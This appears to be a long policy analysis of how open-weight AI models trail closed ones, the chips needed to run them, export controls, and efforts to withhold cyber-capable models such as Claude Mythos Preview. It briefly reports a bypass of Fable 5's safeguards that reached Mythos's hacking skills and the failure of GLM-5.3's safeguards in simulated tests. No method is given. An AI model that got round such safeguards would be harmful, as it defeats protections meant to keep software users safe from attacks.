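| Everyone | Kimi K2.6, about 6 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 months |
| Everyone except Moonshot | GLM-5.1 or better, at most 10 months | Amazon's Ergo or better, at most 6 months |
| No Chinese developer | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 17 months | Amazon's Ergo, 6 months |

The gpt-oss-120b figure, for example, comes from the model's score of 140.8. OpenAI's closed model o1 had passed that level in December 2024, more than 17 months before 29 May 2026. Given the score's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 months. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model from April 2026, may have been a better substitute, but Epoch had not given it an overall score. The two columns use different indexes, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

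By this estimate, if Moonshot had released no models, downloaders would have lost at most three or four months of frontier progress on either date. If no Chinese developer had released any, they would have lost almost a year in May but only three months in December. The December loss was so much smaller because Amazon had published Ergo on the first of that month, two days before Raschka's measurement. In late November, the best American substitute would have been an older and probably weaker model. The fairly short lag without Chinese releases therefore depended on one American company's decision.

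The estimate assumes that the other developers would have built and published the same models anyway. It may be too low, because open-weight developers learn from each other's releases and publish partly in response to them. Or it may be too high, because American companies might have published more to fill the gap. The first effect was probably stronger in 2025, when few American companies were competing to publish the best open model. That is much less clear for late 2026, with Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines all releasing large models.

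### Whether any single release was decisive

Several companies reached similar levels of capability within months of each other, which suggests that no single release mattered much. In April 2026 alone, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published strong new models. Interconnects describes competition among open-weight developers as brutal and says they far outnumber the four substantial providers of closed models. On this view, the capability would have spread at nearly the same time even if any one company had dropped out, because enough others could afford to produce it.

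WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the Intelligence Index, against 44 for both MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. yaroslavvb matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. By those matches, despite GLM-5.2's seven-point lead, people downloading models in June would have been only 16 days further behind the closed frontier without it.

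Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better example of a release that mattered. In late October, before Moonshot published its weights, the best downloadable models scored 32 on the new Intelligence Index, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best closed model scored 58, so its release closed more than half of the gap at once. No other company offered an equivalent download in the weeks before Ergo followed. Ergo took less than four weeks and came fairly close to K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, so the advantage may not have lasted long.

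The argument from competition is therefore convincing about most individual companies, but it doesn't show that release decisions are unimportant. The four record holders compete, but they all need the Chinese government's permission and can learn from the same closed American models. A change in Chinese policy could make all four stop publishing at once, and the lag would then depend on what Amazon and a few other companies chose to release.

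## Who can run an advanced model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The files are useless without chips, much as a rifle is useless without cartridges. After a developer publishes a model and gives up control of the files, somebody else may still control the chips needed to run it.

### Cartridges as a limit on armed groups

A rifle can last for decades, but it needs a new cartridge for every shot. Gobinet and Gramizzi write in *Scraping the Barrel* that neither governments nor armed groups can fight without a sustained supply of ammunition, and that in most conflicts its availability determines which weapons they use. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Rounding out the Gun* (2005), craftsmen in Ghana build weapons for whatever ammunition is on the market, and people in Bougainville and the Solomon Islands made some guns by hand to fit cartridges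 left over from the Second World War.

Drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro depended on ammunition in this way. Pablo Dreyfus, in a chapter of Pézard and Anders's *Targeting Ammunition* (2006), explains that so many guns reached the city in the 1990s that criminals had no immediate need for new ones, even though police seized over 14,000 a year between 1999 and 2003. The head of the police firearms unit said his officers were finding fewer new guns but a lot of new ammunition, and that ammunition trafficking had become the main problem. His unit seized 442,000 rounds between 2002 and 2004.

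The gangs needed a constant supply of cartridges to hold their territory, but they had many sources. They bought from dealers in Paraguay and São Paulo, and from corrupt soldiers and police officers who sold official stocks. In August 2002 police seized 50,000 rounds in Rio and used the lot number on some of the boxes to trace them to a shipment that a Brazilian manufacturer had exported to Paraguay.

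Ammunition can be trafficked even when only one company makes it, although a single source should make it easier to control. FN Herstal's P90 sub-machine gun fires an unusual 5.7 mm cartridge that at first only FN could supply. In August 2005 the Belgian authorities seized two P90s and 21,000 of these cartridges, and found that FN security staff had taken part in the trafficking.

AI chips are more like the P90's cartridges than the Kalashnikov's, because very few companies can make the best ones. But unlike a cartridge, a chip can be reused, so someone who gets enough chips once can keep running models for years, as long as they have electricity.

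### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 10 of them. The published files total about 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 12.

Featherless AI's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* explains that the model consists of 896 "experts", or sub-networks, of which only 16 work on each token. This saves much computation but little memory, because the next token may use different experts.

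The chips also need memory for the text the model is processing. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 that they had run the model on 16 H200s, in two servers of eight. The weights took up 103 gigabytes on each chip, which left room for about 309,000 tokens of text. Another program the user had tried first failed because it loaded about 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip, and doubling the number of chips hardly helped. Running K3 therefore takes some expertise as well as hardware.

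Newer chips have more memory, so one server is enough. AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, and the Hugging Face user names eight Nvidia B300s as the intended set-up.

On 24 November 2026 a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). One copy needs eight of these chips, which would cost about $58 an hour, or $504,000 a year. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market purchase price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. That price presumably includes a large premium for evading export controls, and a rack can hold more than eight chips.

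A year earlier the same chip had rented for $4.55 an hour, so its rental price rose by 58 per cent. Meanwhile, the price of an answer of a given quality had been falling steeply. Better models and software can make each answer cheaper even while chips become more expensive.

### Renting, hosted services and small models

Someone who rents a server pays for every hour, even when the model is idle, so sharing the server makes each answer much cheaper. In the test with 16 H200s, the server produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Each token therefore cost about one-ninth as much, although the typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 seconds to 60.

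Hosted services run each copy of a model for many customers and charge by the token. The AI Security Institute's full-length attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, less than the price of renting eight B300s for an hour. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, advises most teams to use a hosted service for K3 and run only smaller models themselves.

If one host refuses a request, the customer can often take it to another that runs the same open-weight model. Someone who rents chips and runs the model on them has even more freedom, because the chips' owner knows who is paying but may not know what the customer asks the model to do.

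Some models are small enough to run on a home computer. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, about 1/44 as many as K3 has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. If the finding still holds, people without data-centre chips are at most about nine months further behind than people who can run the best open-weight model.

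That is a short delay for a capability that stays dangerous, though heavily distilled models may lag further in practice than their scores suggest. People can also run small models at home only if a developer decides to publish them.

### From one copy to ten thousand

A person who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one copy of a model for an evening, while a government would need thousands of copies running at once to read all its citizens' messages. The table shows the cost of renting different numbers of copies of K3 at the November price, with eight B300s per copy.

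| Copies of Kimi K3 | B300 chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $58 | $504,000 |
| 100 | 800 | $5,750 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $575,000 | $5 billion |

Many companies could afford the first row, but very few organisations could afford the last. Anthropic is one of them. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, which at the November price would rent about 600,000 B300s for the whole quarter, enough for 75,000 copies of K3. (Anthropic used some of its compute for training, and large customers usually pay less than the market price.)

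Spending on data centres is similarly concentrated. In 2025 the four largest American spenders invested at least three times as much as China's main cloud companies, even by the higher estimate of Chinese spending. Spending is only a rough guide to how many chips each company has. The gap in usable capacity is probably wider than the gap in spending, because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips.

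Cheaper chips would not reduce this concentration, because everyone could run proportionally more copies (the performance effect). scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applies this to a race or war between the United States and China. Even if their models were equally good, the country with more and newer chips could run more copies and run them faster.

The best models may also outgrow the hardware that smaller users have. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion weights. A downloadable model of that size would take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, more than twice the memory of eight B300s.

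The Zhipu engineer's argument that few people can run large models at a threatening scale is therefore convincing for mass surveillance. It is much less convincing for hacking, because a criminal can easily afford the $1,000 that GLM-5.3 needed for each working attack on Firefox.

### Chip controls as a supplier's decision

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has published a model's weights. By restricting chips, the most obvious chokepoint, a government can make a capability scarce and expensive for the buyers it targets, even if the model itself is free.

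The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of the effect on training. If a control makes compute *k* times as expensive, and the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of *g* each year, the extra wait in years is

ln(k) / ln(g)

whatever the buyer's budget. Suppose a developer has to replace each Nvidia chip with four from Huawei, the ratio that DeepSeek's founder gave. If the two chips cost the same, the developer would pay four times as much for compute. It would wait an extra 1.3 years if training costs fall 3-fold a year, or nine months if they fall 6-fold. The real delay could be longer, because part of the yearly fall comes from better chips, which the control also restricts. A developer may also be unable to get enough chips at any price, since Huawei's production is limited.

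The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the rules steadily. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of the H200 chip to China case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In guidance of 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies planned to use them.

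Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. In November 2026 the US government moved against this with a new rule, which BIS (2026) said would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception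 for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s at one data centre or several linked ones. That many chips could run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each.

The same 760 chips could also train a fairly capable model, though slowly. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, they would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2.5. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute to use a frontier model and to reproduce an older one, but probably not enough to train a new one every few months or serve millions of customers.

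### Smuggling and rented chips

The best-known accusation concerns Kimi K3. In July, the White House's Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) presents this as fact in its headline but as an accusation in the text. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The public evidence for Kratsios's claim about distillation is weak, so this accusation needs independent support too.

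If Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand, it may not have broken the law. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Smuggling chips into China would be a clearer violation, and the Business Times reports an allegation that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, did this. Downing reports a black-market price for chips, which suggests that some reach buyers illegally but doesn't show how many.

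Nvidia has also begun to restrict Chinese customers' access. Downing reported on 9 November, before the government announced its rule, that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 per cent non-Chinese business. After the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

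The chips in Asia that Chinese companies can no longer rent are still available to others. Ronit Jain, whose company publishes the rental index, told The Business Times that data centres there were trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November. It was already falling in October, so the rule explains at most part of the drop. But if American buyers do take the spare capacity, the controls will have lowered the price of compute for Chinese developers' rivals as well as making it scarcer for the developers themselves.

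### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, and the motives of the people quoted are unknown. Moonshot might keep some access, because the rule allows rentals below the limit.

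A longer interval between major Moonshot releases would leave people who download models further behind the frontier. Suppose each release is three months behind when it appears. If the next one comes six months later, the lag grows to nine months and averages six. If the next one takes a year, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Downloaders would fall less far behind if other companies published good models in between, as Amazon did with Ergo. Moonshot could also keep improving its existing models, as it did when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro. Further training probably takes less compute than starting again.

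Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but has already fallen behind schedule. One of the newspaper's sources said the delay was partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. With both factors involved, the effect of the chip rule is hard to isolate. The rule took effect only in the month of the planned release, so it cannot explain why Z.ai was already late.

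Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the successor would come out around January 2027. If the successor is not out by that summer, the forecast will look more credible, though distillation safeguards could also slow Moonshot.

### Whether scarcity encourages efficiency and open release

Critics of chip controls often argue that they push Chinese developers to get better results from less hardware. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, a user could run it with between a quarter and three-eighths of the memory those models need, and many more people could use a model of that quality. The United States might then have lowered the hardware requirement for everyone while trying to limit one country's developers.

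Developers may build efficient models because they lack chips or, like American companies, because they want to lower their costs. Nobody knows how efficient Chinese models would be if their developers had more chips. Companies with more chips can adopt any method that Chinese developers publish and use it on a larger scale.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, argues that restricting chip sales gives American companies only a few years' lead, because China will eventually develop its own advanced chipmaking. But she also calls compute "the deciding factor" in the competition and wants the United States to invest heavily in chip factories and power. A lead of a few years would be far longer than the current gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which open-weight models trail by four to seven months.

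A shortage of chips may also encourage some companies to publish their models' weights, as it probably did with Moonshot's K3. In that case, controls on China's chips may have helped make a Chinese model available on servers elsewhere.

Even if scarcity encourages open release, developers can only release models they have trained. Mild controls might leave Chinese companies able to train good models but unable to serve all their customers, which would give them a reason to release the models openly. Controls strict enough to double the time between models would leave them with fewer to release.

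## What happened when suppliers held capabilities back

If suppliers decide who gets a capability, a supplier's refusal should delay people for longer than it takes them to find a substitute. Governments tried to withhold shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and in 2026 companies and governments tried to do the same with AI models.

### Missiles that few countries can copy

The early suppliers of these missiles shared them freely. The Soviet Union licensed nine countries to make them, and from 1986 the United States gave the Afghan rebels between 2,000 and 2,500 of its own Stingers. After the Soviet army left, the CIA tried to buy back the unused ones. According to Coll's history of the war, the agency paid $80,000 to $150,000 for each missile, and about 600 were still missing in 1996.

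In November 2002 attackers fired two Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. The following year the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states that coordinate their export controls, tightened its 2000 rules on such missiles. Its members agreed to export them only to governments, to forbid re-export without consent, and to consider whether the buyer could protect them from theft. The United States also helped other countries destroy missiles they did not need or could not guard. By 2011 the State Department had counted more than 32,500 missiles destroyed in over 30 countries since 2003, about 3 per cent of the roughly one million ever made.

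Missiles still spread when governments collapsed. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had accumulated about 20,000. Some months after his fall in 2011, American officials said they and their Libyan partners had secured about 5,000 missiles and components. Air strikes had destroyed many of the rest, but some reached other countries.

The technology leaked much less than the missiles did. In 2007 the Small Arms Survey judged it "quite strictly controlled", though some unlicensed production remained. Export rules explain only part of this. Most states could not have developed or copied such a missile, so they had few alternatives if a supplier refused them. A rebel group could buy rifles at a market if a patron refused to supply them, but to get missiles it needed a sponsor or an army that had lost control of its stocks. Stolen stocks also run down, because each missile can be fired only once.

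AI capabilities are harder for a supplier to keep scarce, because a single other developer can make them widely available by publishing an equally good model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried less about the model's skill at finding software flaws than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and combine these blocks into a complete attack. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

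Outside tests support the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) put the model's ability to exploit security flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

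However, Anthropic was not the only supplier for long. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so people without access to Mythos Preview could pay for a strong alternative that spring, subject to OpenAI's safeguards. In June Anthropic itself began selling Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-based model with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous cyber skills. The public therefore waited two months for most of the new models' capabilities, and longer for unrestricted use of their hacking skills.

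An open-weight model would remove even those restrictions, because users can run it without a company monitoring them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared in mid-June, about ten weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs, citing tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. But both concerned narrow tasks of detecting flaws, while Anthropic had been worried about the ability to build complete attacks. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber skills closer to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

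GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai unveiled it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, some 20 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that its scores at finding flaws were competitive with those of leading American models, but it was well behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at building exploits. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

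| Open-weight model | Time since 7 April | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10 weeks | Detecting flaws (Semgrep) | Roughly in Mythos's range |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 weeks | Short tasks and simulated networks (AISI) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 weeks | Building exploits | Well behind Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 weeks | Attacks of several stages (Irregular) | 3 of 13 completed at least once |
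| GLM-5.3 | 20 weeks | Epoch AI's cyber index | Level with closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier |

Fasano and colleagues counted GLM-5.3 among models similar to Mythos Preview because it could build complete attacks by itself. But Barry measured a lag of six to seven months between open and closed models, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that lag holds, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, is a plausible candidate.

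Open-weight models took about ten weeks to match Mythos Preview at the narrowest task, about five months to acquire the same kind of skill, and probably six months or more to reach its level. Anthropic's decision to restrict access caused only part of that delay. Z.ai would have needed time to train GLM-5.3 whatever Anthropic did, although general access to Mythos Preview might have let Chinese developers distil it and catch up sooner. The restriction more directly affected would-be attackers who could otherwise have rented the model in April.

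### What the defenders did with the time

According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the software's maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

A simple condition shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose defenders get a model D months before attackers get an equally good one. They find a particular flaw after t months, and fixing it everywhere takes another r months. The head start protects users from that flaw only if

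t + r < D

GLM-5.3's weights were released 4.7 months after 7 April. With a head start of that length, defenders would have to find a flaw within the first seven weeks if fixes took three months to install. If fixes took only one month, they would have about 16 weeks. The same restriction therefore helps more when fixes are installed faster, and it doesn't help old equipment that nobody updates.

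Z.ai held a model back for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose on users of their most capable hacking models. By the formula, a two-week delay helps only with flaws that defenders can find and repair almost immediately. Fasano and colleagues report that the strengthened safeguards failed in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, though Anthropic is a competitor, and users of an open-weight model can remove safeguards in any case.

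In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written in June, Saxe argues that Anthropic and the US government helped attackers rather than defenders, because defenders could not get Mythos while attackers could download a nearly equivalent model and run it unobserved. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

Saxe is right that a restricted release leaves out many defenders, since a hospital or a small software company is unlikely to be among the selected partners. But Saxe's argument depends on GLM-5.2 being nearly as useful to attackers as Mythos, and tests by AISI and CAISI suggest that it was not. Saxe also overlooks that excluded defenders can benefit from the selected partners' security fixes by installing the updates.

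By the autumn, disclosures of serious flaws were so frequent that some people spoke of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes overworked emergency teams and an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities, but thinks the strain on those teams looks like a sign that the system is working. One of the worst cases at least partly supports this reading. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on most websites, and PHP's maintainers issued fixes on 21 October. Five days later, SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but that there had been no mass exploitation. Defenders found the flaws first, using closed models, although attackers could already download GLM-5.3.

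### The American order of 12 June

The US government went further than Anthropic had. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

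Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that, by Anthropic's account, the order came because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to Mythos's hacking capabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case, and that people could probably get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which no such order covered. If that is correct, the order did little to stop a determined attacker, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

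On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Fable returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the option to reimpose the controls.

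Fable's users lost access to it for less than three weeks, and they had good substitutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight rival to Opus 4.8, the day after the order. The timing must have been a coincidence, since no developer could prepare such a model overnight.

One test gives an idea of what the users lost. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores from AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The scores use the Elo system, which chess players use to predict results from the difference between two ratings. By the standard formula, the chance that the higher-rated model produces the better document is

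1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings.

| Model | Rating | Chance that Fable 5 does better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,587 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,356 | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,266 | 86% |

Fable outperformed its substitutes, but the best closed substitute, Opus, had a much smaller lead over the free one, GLM-5.2, and would beat it only about 63 per cent of the time. For this kind of work, a foreign company that lost access to every American model would have fallen only slightly further behind than one that lost Fable alone.

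The order may also have affected the argument about Kimi K3. When Moonshot's Randy Xia joked about a 15-day record, he counted from 1 July, the day Fable came back. Fable had also been available for three days before the order, so Moonshot had at most about 18 days of access before it unveiled K3. This makes it even less likely that distilling Fable explains K3's performance.

The government may not have had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown describes treating an AI model as a controlled item, and treating use of a model over the internet as an export, as novel. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.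 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled.

If the government does have this power, it could cut off foreign users of any American AI service. Some European legislators called it a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The order has ended, but it left clients who fear another interruption with a reason to prefer models they can download, many of them Chinese.

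The government also influenced OpenAI without a formal order, by asking it to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "quite" the optimal one. Two of the leading American suppliers were then holding back at the same time, which should have made withholding more effective, but the overlap was too short to show much.

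### Moonshot's filtered training

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit the model's hacking ability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, K3, scored 33 per cent.

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that Moonshot had gained since K3, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone choosing between K3 and K3.1 Pro for an attack would still much prefer K3.1 Pro.

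K3 was already a capable model. In CAISI's tests, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, and outperformed GLM-5.2. The filtered K3.1 Pro was therefore probably better at hacking than any model people could already download, unless GLM-5.3 had reached the same level.

Filtering training data probably removes less capability in hacking than it would in biology, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer can leave out descriptions of attacks, but a model that understands code well enough to repair it will also understand much of what makes it vulnerable, and the developer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the product.

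The method is harder to undo than the safeguards on closed models. Those safeguards block a skill the model still has, and anyone who obtained the weights could remove them. With K3.1 Pro, a user has to teach the model the missing skill, which requires suitable data, expertise and enough chips to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Few criminals have all of these, though a government might. But one group could retrain the model and publish the result, which would give everyone else the skill too.

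Moonshot withheld the material from all users, including its own customers, and the restriction has no end date. This case shows that a developer can publish a model without teaching it everything it could have. But the 9.5-point difference is modest, and open models might close it within months as they improve.

### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as using software to write and alter malicious code for attacks on infrastructure.

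The draft would ban some exports outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technologies of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. Exporting other technologies, including information processing, voice recognition and some AI chip designs, would require permission. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted in the article, summarised the system as a ban on "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones. Much depends on who decides which models belong in each category.

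Two exemptions would limit the effect on foreigners. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They also would not cover the use of Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad.

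The American order had restricted remote use of two closed models, which foreigners could never have copied. Beijing proposed almost the opposite, leaving remote use alone and controlling transfers that put the technology in foreign hands. The Chinese approach is closer to the reasoning behind the missile rules, because a government that allows only remote use can still end it later.

Its effect on new open-weight models is less clear. An unpublished model is not yet in the public domain, so its first release might need permission even though later copies would not. The ministry promised simplified licences for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that it meant to regulate such releases without stopping them. The October draft was milder than the limits officials discussed with companies in July, which went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep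 Its AI Open?* (2026).

From 16 October, exporters had to register certain transfers while they waited for final rules, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Chinese companies kept releasing models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during the comment period, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 eight days after it ended. By late November, the draft had therefore not kept any leading model from foreign users, though it may have discouraged releases that outsiders did not know were planned.

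CNAS points out that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities, so they will sometimes misjudge whether a model should be permitted or restricted. If they wrongly approve an open model, it spreads worldwide. Wrongly refusing one is much easier to correct, because the developer can still release it later.

### Models that are already out

None of these measures could take back a model that people had already downloaded, so controls on release can affect only later models. China recognises this limit by exempting public technology.

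Controls that reached only future production would have been severely limited for rifles. If every factory had stopped making Kalashnikovs in 1990, tens of millions would have remained, many of them usable for decades. A ban on new open-weight models would also leave existing ones in circulation, but those would be a few months behind the frontier on the day of the ban and fall further behind every month. Attackers using last year's model would face defenders using a newer one. Controls that reach only future releases are therefore more useful when the technology improves quickly.

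This reasoning fails when a published model can already do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Chip controls would hardly help either, since the novice needs very little computing power.

### Whether a few months are worth the cost

Some critics think that withholding models does more harm than good. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail in their aims and have serious downsides, and should keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals. Just Security argues that stopping American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

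These arguments are mainly about which country leads, and the evidence so far largely supports them. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and a strong Chinese alternative arrived at about the same time. Kahn quotes critics who expected further losses. Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would go home, and Peter Girnus recalled that attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of encryption software had mostly failed.

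But a restriction can prevent attacks even if it does not preserve a lead. Project Glasswing could succeed without stopping Chinese developers, as long as it gave defenders enough time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Five months was enough for some of that work. Anthropic's restriction also did not cut off customers who already depended on the model, whereas the government's order did, without warning.

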